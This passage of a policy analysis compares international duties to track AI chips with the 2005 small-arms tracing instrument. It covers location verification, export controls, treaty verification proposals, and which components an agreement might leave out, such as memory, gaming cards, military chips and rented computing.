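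The software's main weakness as a control is that the customer has to install it, and a smuggler would not. An auditor could still learn something from a chip that never reports, but only if someone has a record that the customer bought it. A government that accepted location checks without also requiring sale records would therefore miss the chips it most wanted to find. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts or how audits will verify location. It says the system covers more than 100,000 chips, about an eighth of the number American officials had approved for Chinese buyers alone.

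Buyers' reactions suggest they would accept many conditions to get the chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, called the new American rules "another hurdle" in an interview with Martin. He worried that they could end up "vilifying an entire region", but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers win approval. A seller of scarce goods can impose conditions that importers would resist in a negotiation. The experts who met in Geneva in 2018 suggested using the same leverage for guns, by making an import mark a condition of sale.

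### China and the H20

China has shown how a government may react to location reporting that it does not control. In the summer of 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator demanded documents on an alleged back door, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. It claimed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology", according to a news report, *Nvidia warns of disaster*. Nvidia denied the accusations.

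The regulator may have had other motives, such as steering Chinese companies towards domestic chips. But its complaint linked tracking with remote shutdown, and American proposals give it some reason to do so. The Chip Security Act would let officials find a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster plans to go further next year with a bill requiring each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae. A buyer who accepts location checks now could reasonably fear that the seller will later use the same channel to switch the chip off.

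The episode is weaker evidence about the other duties. It does not show that China would object to serial numbers, to a register kept by Chinese officials, or to an exchange in which China also learned where American chips were.

### Duties for buyers and duties at home

The American measures apply mostly abroad. The Chip Security Act covers chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, so a chip that goes from the factory to a data centre in Texas needs no tracking mechanism. Nvidia's software requirement is likewise for cloud companies outside the United States. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the bill, said the aim was to tag any chip that leaves the country "so we can tell what country it goes to", according to Eastland. The main duty on firms at home is to answer the Commerce Department's questions, and their answers stay with their own government.

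In 2005 the governments that wanted strict duties were mostly importers, and they wanted the producers' records. With chips, the United States is the leading producer, and it wants to know what its buyers have done. The American change of attitude is therefore weaker evidence about a future agreement than it seems, because demanding information from others does not commit the United States to providing any. It could be as protective of its own data centres as it was of its position on tracing guns.

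Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must account for their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency and admit its inspectors. Governments have accepted detailed records, foreign access and a central body when they thought the danger was great enough, which is evidence that the 2005 instrument is not the most they would ever accept. But the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises did not take on these duties, and have only volunteered some of their civilian sites for inspection. A similar chip agreement would let the United States and perhaps China inspect other countries without being inspected themselves. That might be easier to negotiate, but it would not cover the two countries with the largest AI programmes.

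The United States has one strong reason to accept obligations itself. The Business Times argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its own chips. American export conditions do not apply to chips that China designs and makes. The more of these chips China uses, the less Washington can learn by tracking Nvidia's products, and the more it would need China to declare its own chips. China would presumably ask for American declarations in return.

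The two governments have started to talk, but about other matters. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios. The same month six technology companies, including Nvidia, signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, the Associated Press reported. None of those measures imposes obligations on chips. An administration that preferred a voluntary accord for its own companies is unlikely to be more willing to bind itself to report chips to Beijing.

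### What treaty proposals ask for

Researchers who design AI treaties want more than either government has offered. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way for countries to check that nobody breaks agreed rules on training large AI models. Inspectors would retrieve evidence of past training from the chips. They would also monitor the supply chain, because a country with a large stock of untracked chips could train a model on those instead.

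The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, published a draft agreement in 2025. The parties would move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities, where an international body would monitor it. The body would also track new chips from the factory until they were installed in those facilities. The threshold is low, since a small company or a university department may own that much.

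Both proposals require outsiders to have access to information about each country's chips, and the draft agreement also requires a central body. Governments refused both for guns in 2005, though the designers would say, with some justification, that nobody can verify an AI agreement without them. The Chip Security Act may already provide a more modest starting point. Rehman notes that the bill lets the Commerce Department record the location and user of every advanced chip the bill covers, and thinks these records could later help verify a treaty. The bill does not require the department to keep them. They would also cover only exports, so a treaty body could learn a lot from them about chips in other countries but nothing about chips that stay in the United States.

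### How likely governments are to accept each duty

No source ranks these obligations by how likely governments are to accept them. The grades are inferences from the tracing talks and from events up to early December 2026, made on the assumption that governments have already agreed which products count as AI chips.

| Duty | Likely acceptance (inference) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number at manufacture | High | Makers can already identify their chips, and a number reveals little |
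| National record of each sale | High | Few sellers, and the records stay with the seller or its government |
| National import record | Medium | Cheap, but unwelcome in countries that profit from resale |
| Location reported to the seller's country | Medium for most buyers, low for China | Buyers need the chips, but lose control of the information |
| Location of a country's own chips reported to a rival | Low | No government has offered it |
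| Answers to foreign queries | Medium among allies, low between the United States and China | Acceptable only with wide grounds for refusal |
| International registry | Low | It would show each country's computing power to the others |

Governments would probably accept import records for AI chips more readily than import marks on guns. An importing country would not need to stamp anything, because the chip already carries the factory's number, and most AI chips go in large consignments to data centres that are hard to hide. An import record, unlike a mark, also stays in the importer's files. Resistance would more likely come from trading hubs, because a government that records every arriving chip must eventually explain where the missing ones went.

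Governments would probably want the same exceptions for foreign queries about chips that they wrote into the tracing instrument, for national security and confidential information. These exceptions would do more harm in a chip agreement, because a government could in good faith refuse many of the queries that matter most to a rival. An army's rifles are a small part of what a tracing request might concern, but military and intelligence agencies may run a large share of the chips that a rival most wants to ask about, often through private cloud companies.

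Some of the low grades could rise with a different design. A government could give an international body a cryptographic fingerprint of its national register, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone altered the list. Inspectors could then ask to see a few entries and check them against real chips. The register would stay in the country, as governments insisted for gun records, but would be harder to falsify. These checks would not reveal chips that the government had never entered, so inspectors would also need the makers' sales figures.

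The duties would probably be binding law within each country, as the Chip Security Act would be for American exporters, but a political text is more likely between countries. Besides the American attitude of 2005, one reason is that a treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate if every senator voted. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, so neither party could approve one alone. The United States can also impose most of what it wants on foreign buyers through export licences, without anyone else's agreement. It would need a treaty mainly to bind China, and China could then hold the United States to the same duties.

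## Which components an AI chip agreement would leave out

A duty to record every AI chip would apply only to the products that the agreement defines as AI chips. In 2005 the delegates' definition of small arms left out ammunition. Negotiators on chips could similarly leave out the memory that feeds the processors, gaming cards that can do some of the same work, or the computing time that data centres rent out. The comparison with ammunition is an inference, because no published rule or proposal draws it.

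### Five questions from the ammunition case

| Question | Answer for ammunition in 2005 |
|---|---|
| Does the mandate name the item? | No, so opponents could say it was out of scope |
| How many units are there? | More than a billion cartridges a year from a single American plant |
| Can makers mark each one cheaply? | Only by lot |
| Who would object? | The United States above all, and perhaps armies that keep their stocks secret |
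| Is a later process a plausible excuse? | Yes, though the process took eighteen years and produced weaker commitments |

The questions about numbers and marking show whether there is a good practical reason to leave out a component, and those about the mandate and a later process show how easily negotiators could defend the omission in public. But objections probably decide the outcome, as they did for ammunition.

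### What the current texts count as an AI chip

American export rules define an advanced chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the strictest category starts at a TPP of 4,800. It also includes chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if they pack enough performance into each square millimetre. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,824.

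Officials have changed what else they measure. The first American chip rules, in October 2022, also limited how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower links. A year after the first rules, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced that limit with one on performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the new criteria as simplified.

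A proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would bring back the data links. Its criteria for a covered chip include a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second, a link bandwidth of 1,100, or a combined 1,700. Nvidia's H20 shows why the drafters might want a bandwidth test. Its TPP is about half the 4,800 threshold, but its memory moves about 4,000 gigabytes a second.

Treaty proposals are less detailed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), applies its threshold of 16 H100s to memory as well as computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would begin with unique identities and a registry for "state-of-the-art" chips only. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements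 About AI Development* (2025) would have owners register their AI chips and where they are located with a central regulator. It also suggests shared export controls on AI chips and "major components".

The House amendment counts a chip's memory and data links, and the institute's draft counts the memory in a cluster, but neither definition treats those parts as separate items.

### Memory stacks and network parts

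High-bandwidth memory is the component that looks most like ammunition, since an accelerator is of little use without it. BIS (2024) added export controls on it in December 2024. BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets companies from the United States and certain allied countries export stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, the company that designs the finished chip must buy the stacks directly.

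The controls apply to loose stacks. Once a packaging plant has joined a stack to a processor, American rules treat the package as a processor if processing is its dominant function. Without that condition, a smuggler could ship stacks in a crude package for the buyer to take apart.

The number of extra records depends on whether an agreement covers parts separately. The draft agreement lists 16 H100s as having 1,280 gigabytes of memory, or 80 each. Each H100 holds its memory in five 16-gigabyte stacks. The network figures below are based on the layout of Nvidia's eight-processor server, the DGX H100.

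| Part | Per server | For one million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 8 | 1,000,000 |
| Memory stacks | 40 | 5,000,000 |
| Switch chips linking the processors in a server | 4 | 500,000 |
| Adapters linking the processors to other servers | 8 | 1,000,000 |
| Switches between servers | About 0.4 | About 47,000 |

The last row assumes 64-port switches in two layers, which can serve clusters of up to 2,048 accelerators at full speed. Larger clusters need a third layer, which would raise the total to about 78,000. Cables, optical modules and the adapters that connect servers to storage would add more.

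A register of every part would therefore need about 6.5 million entries on top of the million for the accelerators. That is a lot of paperwork, but far less than cartridges would require, since factories make hundreds of them for every military weapon. Factories also already track memory stacks through production, because one faulty stack can ruin an expensive package.

An investigator would learn nothing new from most of the 6.5 million entries. Soldiers buy cartridges separately from their rifles, fire them and need more, so a cartridge has its own history. A memory stack stays in the same package as its processor until somebody scraps both, so the accelerator's serial number can cover all five stacks, much as a mark on a gun's frame covers the barrel and slide. The serial number is more reliable than the gun's mark because data centres do not replace memory stacks the way gun owners replace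 barrels.

The comparison with ammunition works better at an earlier stage, after a stack leaves the memory factory and before anyone attaches it to a processor. A country that makes its own processors can use imported stacks to build accelerators that no other government knows about. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that gaps in American controls on this memory are helping China catch up. Leaving out loose memory would matter little in an agreement meant only to find smuggled Nvidia chips, but much more in one that limited how many accelerators each country could make.

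Covering loose memory would be fairly easy because three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. They could report each shipment to a packaging plant, which is closer to recording ammunition by lot than to numbering each round. South Korea might resist reporting its main export customers, and China would resist anything that slowed its own chip industry. Another route is possible because the draft agreement counts advanced-packaging equipment as chip-making equipment, and an authority that monitored the packaging plants would see the memory arrive.

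The case for recording network parts is weaker. Banks and hospitals use many of the same switches and adapters as AI data centres, so a record of every switch would mostly cover equipment that carries ordinary office and internet traffic. The parts would be more useful as evidence. If a company declares 1,000 accelerators but has bought enough switches for 20,000, inspectors could ask why without a register of adapters. An agreement can also refer to connections without recording the equipment. The American rule of November 2026 on rented computing, for example, adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that networks join into one system.

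### Gaming cards

Consumer graphics cards are far more numerous. Manufacturers ship tens of millions for desktop computers each year, and most buyers are private people. The cards have serial numbers, so a maker could report them cheaply, but a record of who owns each one would be a national register of gamers. In 2005, sport shooters' groups lobbied the delegates, and American officials were probably wary of anything that touched civilian guns. Gamers are less organised, but they and the card makers would predictably object.

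Researchers have mostly avoided the problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a technical survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, excludes consumer cards and ordinary processors and leaves the question of whether they could be used to break an agreement to later research. American rules take a middle course, keeping a chip out of the strictest category if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres and its TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, above that limit, so the company released a slower version for China.

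A large gaming café could pass the draft agreement's threshold if a treaty counted gaming cards, because 48 RTX 4090s have more computing power than 16 H100s. This is a reason to leave the cards out, or at least to set a higher threshold for them. Leaving them out would matter little at present, because they have less memory and lack the fast direct links that large training runs depend on. But a developer could still assemble thousands of them to train smaller models or run finished ones.

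The boundary will have to move as the cards improve. The House amendment would let Commerce officials change the technical criteria for a covered chip by publishing a notice, but only starting two years after the administration sends Congress a related strategy. An international agreement that governments could revise only by consensus would adapt more slowly, as the dispute over new gun materials showed.

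Small orders raise a similar difficulty. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have exempted low-volume purchases, such as those by universities (Semafor, *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence*, 2025). The November 2026 rule removed that exemption along with most of the rest (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). A smuggler can split a large purchase into many small ones, so any such exemption needs a record of the buyers, which defeats some of its purpose.

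### Accelerators already in use

Data centres already hold several million AI accelerators. A future agreement might apply only to chips sold after a certain date, and American lawmakers have often drafted rules this way. For instance, a version of the Chip Security Act published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would impose no requirements on chips that stay where they are.

Government buying rules have a similar exemption. From December 2027, American agencies may not buy certain semiconductors, mostly from named Chinese makers. But the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) explains that agencies need not remove products installed before the ban or stop buying spare parts for existing equipment. Although the rule does not concern AI chips, it is an example of a government exempting equipment it already owns to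 avoid the cost of replacing it.

Most installed accelerators already have a factory identity, so bringing them into an agreement would be easier than marking an army's old rifles. The owner would have to list the chips and let somebody check the list. A July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act (House Rules Committee 2025) allowed on-site audits, inventories and sworn accounts by American companies as alternatives to location signals, and none of these requires changing the chip. Older chips would be harder to authenticate because Nvidia's software can authenticate only its two newest generations.

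Governments have also begun to make demands about installed chips. Under the November rule, a foreign data centre may need American permission for chips it already has if it starts using them for restricted customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use.

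Leaving out installed chips would do the most harm at the start, because every accelerator in the world would be exempt and governments that expected the agreement would have had a reason to buy early. The exemption would then shrink as data centres replaced their accelerators, which they do after several years, while a well-kept rifle works for decades. If a large part of today's stock is obsolete by the early 2030s, a negotiator could reasonably argue that the agreement should cover new chips first. That argument would not work for an agreement that limits each side's total computing power, because nobody can check such a limit without knowing the starting total.

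### Chips held by armed forces

Neither large power has offered to tell the other about its military chips. American export rules deal with foreign armies. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for sales of the H200 to China, sets conditions on military users and on remote access but does not regulate what the Pentagon owns. The draft agreement defines a covered cluster as "any set of AI chips", which on its face includes military ones, but no government wrote it.

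Governments might want to leave out military chips, as they have left military uses out of other AI agreements. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention leaves out national defence. The 2005 tracing instrument does cover military weapons, but it has a lenient rule on marking them and lets governments refuse traces on national security grounds. An AI chip agreement might likewise cover military chips in principle but let governments withhold the details.

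An exemption would also need a boundary, which is harder to draw for chips than for rifles. If the exemption depended on who owned the chips, it would not cover the commercial data centres where armed forces rent capacity. The Pentagon has had cloud contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle since 2022. If it depended on who used the chips, a company could try to exempt all the chips in a building by taking on one military customer. Some installations fit neither description. El Capitan, a supercomputer with more than 40,000 AMD accelerators, simulates nuclear weapons but belongs to the Department of Energy.

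There are relatively few military chips, and they already have serial numbers, so there would be no practical reason to leave them out of an agreement. Governments would refuse to include them anyway. They could easily promise to cover these chips later, but the promise would be hard to believe because their reason for secrecy would remain.

### Rented computing time

The question of what the mandate covers has already come up for rented computing. BIS once advised companies that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the seller sends the user no goods, software or technology (guidance quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). In December 2025, the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) said that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote access and presented a bill to grant that authority.

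The House took up its version of the bill in January 2026 (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). At the end of July it was still moving through Congress (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility*, 2026). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complained in its policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defined cloud services too narrowly.

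In November BIS acted without the new law, with the stated aim of stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). It also claimed that its older ban on exports "for an entity" based in China had always covered some remote use, such as a Chinese customer taking more than half of a data centre's capacity. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this claim because companies had built data centres across Southeast Asia on the opposite assumption. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims "significant but contestable".

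In 2005, opponents of including ammunition argued that the mandate excluded it by not mentioning it. BIS, by contrast, interpreted a vague phrase to include remote use. A single agency can adopt its own reading until a court or Congress objects, but delegates who work by consensus cannot. If a treaty mentioned only "AI chips" and "transfers", governments with a veto would have the same dispute again, so anyone who wanted it to cover rented computing would need the text to include it explicitly.

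The new rule also has limits. Suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides restricted customers with more than 12 million TPP. That equals about 758 H100s, while the draft agreement would apply from 16. The threshold covers one data centre or several linked ones, so a customer could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites without the suppliers needing a licence, though training a single large model across those sites would be difficult. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems is exempt if the parties file a report.

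Even one such site is useful. Running at full speed for 90 days, 758 H100s would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. At a more realistic third of that speed, they would still perform about six times as many operations as OpenAI needed to train GPT-3 in 2020. That is far less than a leading model of 2026 requires, so the threshold separates large projects from small ones but does not stop the small ones.

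In some ways, rented computing is more like ammunition than memory is. Customers use it up and come back for more, sellers can divide it among many buyers, and access to it can matter more than who owns the hardware. But a gunman needs a gun to fire the cartridges, so police could still trace the gun under an instrument that left out ammunition. A customer can rent computing without ever holding a chip, so even a perfect register of chips would not show who was renting them.

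Recording cloud use of chips is easier than recording cartridges, because a data centre stays in one place and bills its customers. It is harder to establish who is behind an account. The November rule makes exporters obtain evidence that a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter is presumed to know of the restricted use. Cloud companies would object to giving their customer lists to foreign officials, and host countries such as Malaysia would fear losing business. Governments could plausibly say that services need a separate agreement, and leaving them to a later process would suit most governments.

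### Which omissions would matter most

| Item | Covered now? | Cheap to mark or record? | Likely objectors | Harm if an agreement omits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Export rules cover loose stacks | Yes, by shipment | South Korea, China | Small for tracking, larger for limits on production |
| Network equipment | Not by the current chip thresholds, though a House amendment would count link speed | Yes, but of little use | Switch makers, ordinary users | Small |
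| Gaming cards | Only the fastest | Yes for makers, no for owners | Gamers, card makers | Small, but growing |
| Installed accelerators | Partly, if their use changes | Yes, from owners' lists | Data centre owners | Large at first, then shrinking |
| Military chips | No | Yes, but secret | Governments themselves | Large between rivals |
| Rented computing | By the United States, above a threshold | Yes, from bills | Cloud companies, host countries | Large |

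Which omission matters most depends on the agreement's purpose. If it is meant to keep American chips from Chinese companies, leaving out rented computing is the most serious omission, because renting is the easiest lawful substitute for smuggling. Leaving out American and Chinese military stocks would hardly matter, since the Pentagon is not suspected of smuggling chips to China. If the agreement is meant to stop both governments from training certain models, the military exemption is at least as serious as the omission of rented computing, because either government could move the forbidden training into a military program.

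Military chips are also the omission governments are most likely to insist on. Leaving them out could matter less than it seems, because so few companies make accelerators. If each maker reported its total output and each government listed its civilian chips, subtracting the civilian chips from the total would give a rough estimate of the number exempted, without revealing where any of them were. This estimate is impossible for rifles, which come from many factories over many decades. It would work for chips only if China agreed to have its makers report their output as fully as Nvidia did.
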